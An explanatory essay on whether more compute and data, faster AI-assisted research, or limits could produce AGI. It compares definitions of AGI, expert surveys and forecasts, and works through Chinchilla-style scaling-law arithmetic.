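# Can Scale, Speed or Restraint Produce Artificial General Intelligence?

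## What the dispute is about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Definitions differ over which tasks to include, and over whether to judge a system by the skills it already has or by its ability to learn new ones. Several large companies are trying to build AGI, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, states this aim in its charter. People who think AGI is possible disagree about what would produce it. Some expect it to come from more computing power and data. Others expect AI to do more and more of the research, and the faster research to supply whatever current systems lack. A smaller group thinks AGI depends on limits, but its members use that word for two quite different things.

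### How developers make a current model

The dispute is mostly about large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. Each model is a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text cut into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next.

In pretraining, developers start with random parameters and run the model over trillions of tokens of text and other data. At each position, the training program computes a penalty called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.11 if the model gave that token a 90% chance, 0.69 at 50%, and 4.6 at 1%. The program then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and moves on to more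 text. Researchers judge the result by the average loss on text that the model has not seen, where lower is better. The model learns things like grammar and geography to the extent that they help predict the text, without anyone programming them in.

All this takes compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Pretraining compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so doubling both roughly quadruples it. "Scale" usually means the quantity of compute, data and parameters, as distinct from better methods or better-chosen data.

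After pretraining, a model is good at continuing text but much less good at completing tasks. Developers therefore train it further with reinforcement learning (RL), which uses rewards. The model attempts a task many times, such as solving a math problem with a known answer or writing a program that has to pass certain tests. A grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make outputs like the successful ones more likely.

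Compute can also help after training. A model can write a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or produce several answers from which a program picks one. This inference compute often improves the result without changing the model's parameters. Because the parameters stay the same, whatever the model worked out is normally lost when the session ends unless someone saves it. "More compute" may therefore mean a bigger pretraining run, more RL or longer reasoning, and someone who reports that scaling has stalled may have only one of these in mind.

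### Three claims and how to read them

The scale claim is that developers can reach AGI by adding compute, data and parameters to roughly the methods they already have. The speed claim is that AGI will come from fast research. Its defenders can accept that today's methods lack something important, because they expect researchers and their AI tools to find it. In the strongest version, each generation of AI helps build the next one faster, which is called recursive self-improvement.

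The restraint claim is that limits produce AGI, and it can refer to two kinds of limits. Resource limits are scarce data, memory, time or energy under which a system must learn and act. The idea is that a learner without room to store every example has to find the rule behind them. Development limits are deliberate choices to slow, cap or narrow what developers build, such as the pause on giant AI experiments demanded in an open letter in March 2023. A company racing to build AGI could still choose to train its model on very little data, and a government could freeze development at a point where every model still trains on most of the public internet. Evidence for the value of one kind of limit is therefore not evidence for the value of the other.

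Each of these claims can be about what is sufficient for AGI, what is necessary for it, or what merely helps.

| | Sufficient | Necessary | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | More compute, data and parameters produce AGI with roughly current methods | No method reaches AGI without very large amounts of compute and data | Larger models do better, other things being equal |
| Faster development | Faster research finds whatever is missing | Research at the ordinary human pace never gets there | Faster research shortens the wait |
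| Resource limits | Scarcity is enough to make a learner general | A learner with plenty of everything never becomes general | Scarcity pushes a learner toward general rules |
| Development limits | Slowing or narrowing development leads to AGI | Unrestrained development fails to reach AGI | Some limits improve the chances of reaching AGI |

Each reading of the claim about scale needs different evidence. Scale is not sufficient for AGI if there is an essential ability it never supplies. Training an AGI on a desktop computer would show that scale isn't necessary. The claim that scale helps is easy to support, and hardly anyone in the debate denies it.

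People often talk past each other by answering a claim in one column with a claim from another. In February 2025 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the news agency AFP that human-level AI would not come "by just scaling up LLMs" (large language models), as Fortune (2025) reported. The word "just" makes this a denial that scale is sufficient. LeCun can therefore agree with a defender of scale who replies that bigger models have kept beating smaller ones, since that only shows that scale helps. Nor does his remark support a critic who concludes that the money going into data centers is beside the point, because scale could still be necessary.

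Most of the disagreement is about the sufficient reading. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND, call it arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting and divide it into two questions. The first is whether scaling laws, the fitted formulas that predict loss from model size, data and compute, will keep delivering gains at larger sizes. The second is whether the abilities that come with lower loss will ever amount to general intelligence. Both sides expect test scores to keep rising, so rising scores alone cannot settle the dispute. Sarma and colleagues would instead test whether the largest new models can handle tasks unlike anything in their training, questions of cause and effect, and long multistep problems.

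### How opinion divides

Sarma and colleagues sort expert views into three types. They had language models write most of their first draft, then checked and revised it themselves.

Scaling maximalists expect continued scaling of current designs, together with AI-assisted research, to produce AGI between the late 2020s and the early 2030s. They consider better algorithms a minor extra. The report's example is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude. Amodei wrote in 2024 that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", and in January 2026 he predicted that models would reach the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years.

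Paradigm shift advocates think that deep learning, the training of large layered networks of parameters, is a sound foundation but not enough. The more optimistic among them call for specific innovations and expect AGI from the mid-2030s to the 2040s. The more skeptical think that deep learning will hit fundamental limits, and expect AGI in the 2050s or later. LeCun, also a paradigm shift advocate, argues that models that generate text token by token lack a world model (an internal model that predicts how an environment changes), contact with the world through the senses, and the ability to plan. In 2024 he still estimated that human-level AI was "several years if not a decade" away, with a real chance of much longer. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, is more skeptical than LeCun.

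Economic skeptics doubt that AGI-level ability would change the economy quickly, given regulation, the slow build-out of robots and factories, and the trouble firms have reorganizing. An economic skeptic can still expect AGI in a few years.

The typology is useful for classifying people, but it fits the three claims badly. The maximalist type combines the scale and speed claims. Amodei describes a mechanism in which AI that is good at coding and research helps to produce its successor. This is a version of the speed claim, and it could work even if scaling today's methods would never be enough. Some paradigm shift advocates reject both claims, arguing that current systems fall short of AGI and lack the creativity to invent the design that would reach it. The typology has no type for either sense of restraint, or for people who think AGI has already arrived. Four academics at the University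 of California, San Diego, made that case in *Nature*, as Erika Johnson describes for the university.

The survey people usually cite on this question comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society. It had 475 respondents and appeared in the society's report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). When asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The question was whether scaling would be enough, and it covered every current approach. Live Science's headline, *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, implies that today's models contribute nothing toward that goal, which a respondent who considers scale necessary but insufficient would deny. The article also narrows the question to language models.

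The 76% also depends on who answered. About 20% of the respondents were students, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, and 19% worked in corporate research, where developers build the largest models. Just over half were in North America. Respondents chose which topics to answer. About 55% took the questions on reasoning and 31% took those on robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% is probably a share of those who chose the AGI questions, not of all 475. Many respondents favored symbolic AI, an older tradition that uses explicit rules and logic. Of those who took the reasoning questions, 61.8% thought that human-level reasoning would require at least half of the techniques to be symbolic. The 76% is still a large majority, and none of this makes it wrong. But AAAI published the result in March 2025, so it doesn't reflect how respondents would judge the models of 2026.

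The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 70% of respondents opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms exist. Their answers concern whether a pause is wise, not whether limits on development could themselves lead to AGI.

More recent opinion comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a repeated survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel includes 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, along with superforecasters, people with excellent records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports answers from April and May 2026 about when AI will reach a demanding milestone. To meet it, a commercially available system must, in every mainly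 non-physical occupation, outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of that job's economically useful non-physical tasks, measured against human performance in 2025. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047 under the same assumption. Because the dates are conditional, someone who holds both median expert views gives the milestone only about a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), and even odds by some date between 2050 and 2065.

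The question is also about what a majority of the panel will come to agree on, which is not quite the same as whether AGI will exist. The Forecasting Research Institute has made a mistake with this kind of wording before, when it reported an earlier question that asked panelists to predict others' views. Readers discussed the error in comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute revised the text.

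Dates like these mean little unless the milestone is specified. The year 2047 was also the median forecast in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, but for machines that outperform humans at every task. Sarma and colleagues point out that the same survey's median for the full automation of labor was 2116, 69 years later, though the two milestones sound similar. The medians also hide a lot of disagreement. Across all the questions in the panel's early rounds, Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in expert forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A date also doesn't show how an expert expects the milestone to be reached. An expert who answers 2050 may think that compute has to grow until then, or that the milestone depends on an idea nobody has had yet.

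The panel may be slow to catch up with the technology. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked for forecasts of the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The figure stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

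## What would count as artificial general intelligence

People can agree about what a model does and still disagree about whether it is AGI. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Neither named a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. Shane Legg, who co-founded Google DeepMind and helped introduce the term AGI, thought both claims were premature. He kept to his earlier forecast of a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese article based on Financial Times reporting.

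That November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) said in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize, while editing a podcast is ordinary skilled work. Patel calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence and has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities. Whether GPT-6 is narrow depends on how general intelligence is defined, which makes Patel's example a useful test case.

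### Achieving goals in any environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their mathematical version, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. A chess program would observe the board, choose a move and receive a reward for winning. Universal intelligence adds up the agent's success in all possible environments, with more weight on simple ones:

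Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- Υ(π) is the universal intelligence of the agent π. An agent is any rule for choosing the next action from the history so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward from the history so far.
- E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
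- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.

Each extra bit in an environment's description halves the environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits, about one in a million. Legg and Hutter base this on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An agent has to guess what kind of environment it is in, and these weights favor agents that try simple guesses first.

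Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, would get a very low score. It plays chess superbly but can do nothing else, and chess has a small weight. Legg and Hutter point out that it would score lower than a crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards and usually repeats the best one.

GPT-6 can do something useful in far more environments than Deep Blue can. Failing as Patel's video editor would barely lower its score, because the formula gives almost no weight to an environment that takes an enormous program to describe, such as one containing Patel, an audience and their taste in video. Most things people care about get almost no weight for the same reason. Legg and Hutter wonder whether humans would score much higher than some machine learning algorithms. The formula also sets no threshold for AGI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a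 Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, treats the score as a continuum and places AGI at roughly the level of a median human.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly because Kolmogorov complexity is not computable. A practical test could only estimate the score from a sample of environments. The weights also depend on the reference computer, and choosing a different one can reverse the ranking of two agents. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the formula.

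The formula has no term for the compute, data or built-in knowledge behind an agent, which is its most important feature for the debate about scale. If more compute produces a system that succeeds in more environments, that system counts as more intelligent under the formula.

### Learning new skills from little experience

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, makes those inputs central. With unlimited training data or built-in knowledge, Chollet argues, developers can "buy" any amount of skill at a given task, and the resulting system may be useless at everything else. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks. In slightly simplified notation:

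Intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ P(C) × GD ÷ (priors + experience)]

Here θ is the level of skill that counts as solving a task, and ω is the value of reaching it. C is a course of training that brings the system to that level, P(C) is the probability of that course, and the sum runs over all such courses. Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains before training. Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives during training, measured on the same scale as priors.

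GD stands for generalization difficulty, a number between 0 and 1. It is the share of the solution still missing after combining the system's starting state with the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples. GD is high when that program is a poor guide to new problems. Chollet illustrates this with points on a line, where the training examples are −0.75, labeled false, and 0.15, labeled true. The simple rule that only numbers above zero are true fits both examples but fails on a new point, −0.1, whose correct label is true. A longer program that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearest one would get it right.

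Under Chollet's measure, if two systems reach the same skill on the same task but one needs four times as much prior knowledge and experience, that one gets a quarter of the credit. Chollet also differs from Legg and Hutter in including only tasks that matter to humans. He thinks a fair test should require only knowledge that people seem to be born with, such as a sense of small numbers or an understanding that objects don't vanish. He based the ARC-AGI puzzles on this proposal.

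Strictly speaking, the formula doesn't apply to a finished model with fixed parameters. Chollet calls that a skill program and reserves the term "intelligent system" for the process that produces it. The training process still gets some credit for GPT-6's mathematics, since the solutions didn't exist yet and couldn't have been in the training data. But the formula divides that credit by all the mathematics the model was trained on beforehand. Failing at video editing counts against a model much more under Chollet's definition than under Legg and Hutter's. A newly hired editor learns an employer's preferences from a few rounds of comments, and Patel complains that models can't learn on the job like this.

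More training data can therefore raise a model's skill without raising its intelligence. Scale leads to AGI in Chollet's sense only if larger models also need less experience to learn something new.

Chollet doesn't present efficient learning as the only correct definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. A surgical patient, for example, cares how good the surgeon is now, and very little about how many years of practice that took.

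### Doing paid work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. Sarma and colleagues' RAND report uses a similar definition. Under these definitions, how a system learned, or whether it can still learn, matters only if it affects the system's work.

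The charter's definition doesn't specify whether "most" refers to tasks, hours or wages, or whether physical work counts. It also doesn't specify how reliable the systems must be, which makes a large difference. *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, reports that GPT-6 Astra can work independently for about 12 hours if a 50% success rate is enough, but for only 70 minutes if the required rate is 80%.

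The most direct evidence comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025), which tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients paid professionals to complete. The agent receives the brief and the client's files and has to produce the finished work. Human evaluators compare the result with the professional's, and the score is the percentage of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

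The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gave scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. So Astra's work fell short of the professional's on roughly four out of five projects.

That is very fast progress, but 41.3% is not "most", and even a score above 50% wouldn't show that AI meets the charter's definition. The index covers projects that a freelancer can do remotely from a written brief, which are a small part of paid work. A tie counts as a success in the index, whereas the charter requires AI to outperform people. Many jobs also consist of a long series of projects for one employer, during which a person learns what the employer wants.

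An AI that fails at video editing could still be AGI under the charter, because "most" allows exceptions. Solving Millennium Prize problems is weak evidence of AGI, since hardly any paid work consists of proving theorems. But Patel doesn't regard video editing as an exception, and says AI is still worse than humans at almost everything. Legg also doubts that Astra meets OpenAI's definition.

The charter refers to "systems", in the plural. A company could in principle meet it by training hundreds of models, each on a huge amount of data from one occupation, even if none of them could learn a new trade. The charter is therefore much easier to meet through scale than Chollet's definition, because it fully counts skill that comes from large amounts of training data.

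### Matching people, ability by ability

*Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) rates systems by how well they perform and over how wide a range of non-physical tasks. An "emerging" AGI is about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better. A "competent" AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" AGI reaches the 90th percentile, and a "virtuoso" AGI the 99th. A "superhuman" AGI outperforms everyone. The paper rated the language models of 2023 as emerging. The competent level fits most earlier uses of the term AGI, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026).

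Genewein and colleagues define AGI as the competent level, but describe that level as median human performance on most cognitive tasks. The difference between the median human and the median skilled adult matters to Patel's case. Most people have never edited a video professionally, so GPT-6 might well edit as well as the median person while remaining much worse than the median editor. Under either definition, GPT-6's mathematics counts as success in one area, however impressive. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks already, because current models are superhuman at some things and still not general enough.

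DeepMind has since moved toward testing separate abilities. The Chinese writer Wu Jiangfeng reports in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (2026) that the company now divides AGI into ten cognitive dimensions for evaluation. 凤凰网科技 gives the company's current definition as an AI system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, which is much stricter than requiring most of them. If GPT-6 can't edit videos because it lacks one of those abilities, it doesn't meet this definition, however good it is at mathematics.

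*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed version of this approach. The paper, whose 33 authors include Gary Marcus as well as people far more optimistic about deep learning, defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from about a century of statistical work on human ability tests. Each ability is worth 10 points, and AGI means scoring all 100.

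| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, correct usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that learned habits don't solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information during a task | 2 | 4 |
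| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics in 2025 because the scale stops at the level of a proficient, well-educated adult, so a successor that solves a Millennium Prize problem would score no higher. Patel's other example, a video editor, has to understand what is in the footage and remember last week's comments. GPT-5 scored zero on both visual reasoning and storing new memories. One of the memory tasks is to format a balance sheet to a standard that the user explained earlier in the week. GPT-6 may have no official score, since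 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their website in August 2026.

Developers can partly make up for a model's missing memory by feeding old documents back in as input. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", meaning the use of a strength to cover for a weakness. They argue that it takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context. Someone who accepts the charter's definition can reply that a workaround is fine if the work gets done. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately avoid economic tests. They mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft considered $100 billion in profit a mark of AGI and object that the iPhone has generated billions without being generally intelligent.

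The total can mislead, as the authors acknowledge. A system with no long-term memory could still score 90, even though the lack would cripple it. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore combines the ten scores in a way that penalizes imbalance. The ordinary average lets a strong ability make up for a weak one. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is zero if any score is zero, as happens with GPT-5. The paper averages over a range of such means, from lenient to strict, which gives GPT-5 about 24% instead of 57%. This recalculates the same test results, so it doesn't show how later models would do.

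Another objection is that the tests may miss what matters. *A bad definition of AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an imaginary hairdresser who cuts your hair exactly as you asked and then tells you it looks awful. The author thinks language models are shallow in a similar way that nobody has managed to define, so a list of measurable abilities may leave it out.

The increase from 27 to 57 points is also poor evidence that scale leads to AGI. Twelve of the 30 new points come from tests that involve images or sound, which GPT-4 couldn't handle at all in this assessment. Long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval and speed contributed nothing to the increase. The authors listed lasting learning and made-up answers among the remaining barriers, and thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year.

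### The case that AGI has already arrived

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023) that the leading language models of the time were already general. Those models could discuss almost any topic, work in many languages, and follow instructions for tasks nobody had trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared them to ENIAC, which was slow and awkward but was still the first general-purpose electronic computer.

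Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* in 2026 that critics demand too much of machines. They say general intelligence doesn't require perfection or mastery of every field, because no person has either. We attribute general intelligence to other people based on what they can do, and the four academics ask us to judge machines by the same standard.

This is a good but incomplete answer to Patel's example. Most mathematicians couldn't replace a video editor tomorrow either, and nobody calls them narrow intelligences. But a mathematician who wanted the job could probably learn it within months and would still know how to do it a year later. If GPT-6 can't do that, the comparison with people favors Patel. The disagreement is then about whether general intelligence includes the ability to keep learning.

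In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd replies that current AI is superhuman at some cognitive tasks and worse than almost all humans at others. Todd concludes that it is impressively general but not yet AGI on the most prominent definitions. The *Nature* article relies on much the same facts but applies a less demanding standard for AGI.

It also matters whether a single model or a group of agents is being judged. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* that AGI may arrive as a society of agents whose collective abilities exceed those of any one model. A group of specialized agents with shared records might meet Patel's standard even if no single model could. People who count the whole group as the AGI can expect progress from better organization and more inference compute, without any change to the underlying model.

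### Doubts about the target itself

Some researchers think AGI is the wrong goal. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (LeCun and co-authors, 2026) argues that humans aren't general either, because they are good at what evolution and practice have prepared them for and bad at a vast number of other tasks. The paper instead proposes aiming for AI that can learn to exceed humans at any task that matters, and judging it by how quickly it adapts. On this view, it is fine for a model to do mathematics and be unable to edit videos, and what matters is how long it would take to become a good editor. This is close to Chollet's concern with learning, but it doesn't require one system to be broadly competent.

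In *AGI is not a milestone*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) doubt that crossing any threshold of ability would have sudden consequences. Businesses need years to reorganize around a new technology, so a system might pass every test of AGI and change little at first. If we define AGI by its economic effects instead, we'll recognize it only after those effects have happened. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather know how many video editors lose work, and how fast, than whether GPT-6 counts as AGI.

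### Which disputes about scale remain

Aguilera Briones used several of these approaches to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Based on sources from 2024 and 2025, the claim passed only where AGI was defined as performance on tasks. It failed under definitions based on levels of capability, human ability tests and learning efficiency. The economic definition was inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing labor, and the skeptical view rejected the yes-or-no question. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and the evidence is now old, but the exercise shows that much of the argument depends on how AGI is defined rather than on the models.

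Some disputes about scale disappear once people choose a definition. Chen and colleagues can accept every score in Hendrycks and colleagues' table and still maintain that scale has already produced AGI. The two groups disagree about whether a system without lasting memory qualifies, and more experiments with larger models wouldn't resolve that. Critics often object that a language model is trained on far more text than a person could read in many lifetimes. For Chollet this is a serious objection to the scale claim, but under the definition in OpenAI's charter, the amount of text matters only if it makes the model worse at its work or too expensive to use. Arguments about robots are irrelevant under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition because it leaves out physical skills.

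Sarma and colleagues report that experts who agree on a definition of AGI still disagree widely about when it will arrive, even when they are colleagues with similar backgrounds and the same evidence. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, the open question is whether a larger model would ever score above zero on memory storage or whether that requires a different design. Under the charter's definition, it is how much of the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index came from compute, and whether more compute can extend that rise to most paid work. Under Chollet's definition, it is whether larger models learn new tasks from fewer examples.

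People who agree that GPT-6 isn't AGI can still disagree about how to build it. A defender of scale would train a bigger model. Patel expects AI that is good at machine learning research to find the missing abilities, perhaps within a year of a system like GPT-7 or GPT-8.

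## The argument that more compute and data are enough

The case for reaching AGI by training bigger models has four premises:

1. Loss falls predictably as training compute grows.
2. Models with lower loss have broader abilities.
3. Developers can get the compute and data that AGI would take.
4. AGI requires no ability that lies beyond the reach of this kind of training.

Someone who accepts all four premises should accept that scale is sufficient for AGI. The first premise has the strongest evidence. The second is harder to establish because loss only measures how well a model predicts text. A critic can accept the first two and still reject the conclusion, either because the data will run out or because AGI needs something that prediction never supplies, such as a lasting memory.

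### The bitter lesson and the scaling hypothesis

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning, looked back on 70 years of AI research. He concluded that general methods that make use of computation win in the end, by a large margin. Researchers usually work as if the available compute were fixed, which makes it sensible to build in what people already know about a problem. A chess programmer might write rules about which positions are good. But compute keeps getting cheaper, and before long a simpler method that can use more of it overtakes the hand-built one. Chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision all followed this pattern, as the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) recount in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*

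Sutton favors methods that can use more compute, and making a model larger is only one way to use it. Michael Nielsen, in notes on the essay, identifies search and learning as the two methods that stand out. A chess program that searches more moves ahead uses more compute without getting any bigger. People also had to invent each of the methods that won, and nothing in that history suggests that next-token prediction is the last of them. Sutton's later criticism of language models is consistent with the lesson.

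Sutton's argument also depends on compute getting cheaper, but falling prices explain less than half of the recent growth in compute. According to Genewein and colleagues, the compute that a dollar buys has grown by about 1.5 times a year, while spending on hardware has grown by about 2.5 times a year. The argument does not guarantee that companies will keep raising their budgets.

The writer Gwern made a bolder claim in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). OpenAI had just announced GPT-3, which was 117 times larger than GPT-2 and could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had trained it to do so. Gwern's "strong scaling hypothesis" is that once researchers have a design that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and sophisticated behavior will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. Gwern attributed a weaker version to DeepMind,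 in which AGI still requires researchers to find the right algorithms one module at a time, and scale makes each module better.

Scale is sufficient for AGI only in the strong version of the scaling hypothesis, and even that version depends on the training data as well as model size. Gwern describes neural networks as lazy because they learn shortcuts unless the data is so varied and difficult that shortcuts stop working. Training a huge model on narrow data therefore wouldn't test the hypothesis.

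### How loss falls with compute

Gwern relied on a regularity that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. The team, mostly at OpenAI and including Dario Amodei, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting those that encode vocabulary and word position. Loss followed a power law, so multiplying compute by a given factor always cut the loss by the same percentage. The exponent was about −0.05, so doubling compute lowered the loss by 3.4% and multiplying it by ten lowered it by 11%. The pattern held as compute grew by a factor of about a hundred million. Changing the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on the loss.

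This first law can't hold forever. It sets no minimum loss, so with enough compute the loss would approach zero, but no one can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues themselves pointed out that the curve had to flatten eventually.

The paper also gave developers poor advice. It recommended using a tenfold increase in compute to train a model with 5.5 times as many parameters on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and found that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Training works best if this rate comes down by the end of the run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning-rate schedule for every run and estimated the results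 of short runs from the middle of longer ones, before the rate had come down. This made short runs look worse than they were.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training a model called Chinchilla with about as much compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters instead of Gopher's 280 billion, but it trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher.

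They summarized their runs in a formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the pretraining loss, averaged over tokens.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the floor, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from having a limited number of parameters.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from training on a limited amount of text.
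- A, B, α and β are constants chosen to fit the training runs.

The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Gopher, the size term is 0.052 and the data term is 0.251, for a total loss of 1.993. For Chinchilla, the size term is 0.084 and the data term is 0.163, for a total of 1.937. Limited data added far more to Gopher's loss than limited size did, so using fewer parameters and more tokens reduced the total.

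### What it takes to halve the loss

The last two terms together are the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove. To see how fast it falls, start from the approximation that training takes C = 6ND operations. A developer with a fixed budget can then have 1% more parameters by giving up about 1% of the tokens. The trade lowers the size term by α percent and raises the data term by β percent. At the best split there is nothing left to gain from trading in either direction, so the two effects cancel:

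α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The two terms therefore stay in a fixed ratio and shrink together as compute grows. That happens if N grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)) and D in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)). Putting either of these back into the formula gives

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With the published values, the exponent is 0.34 × 0.28 ÷ 0.62, or about 0.154. Halving the reducible loss therefore requires 2^(1/0.154), or about 90, times as much compute.

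Suppose a model has a reducible loss of 0.25, about the same as Chinchilla's, and a total loss of 1.94. A successor trained with 91 times the compute would have half the reducible loss, for a total of about 1.81. Another halving would take another factor of 91, or about 8,300 times the original compute, and would bring the total to 1.75. The first model assigns the correct next token a probability of about 14%, taking the geometric mean over all tokens. The second assigns it 16%, and a perfect predictor would assign it 18%.

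Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. At that rate, each halving takes a little over three years. Each halving also requires roughly ten times as much text, which is why premise 3 matters so much.

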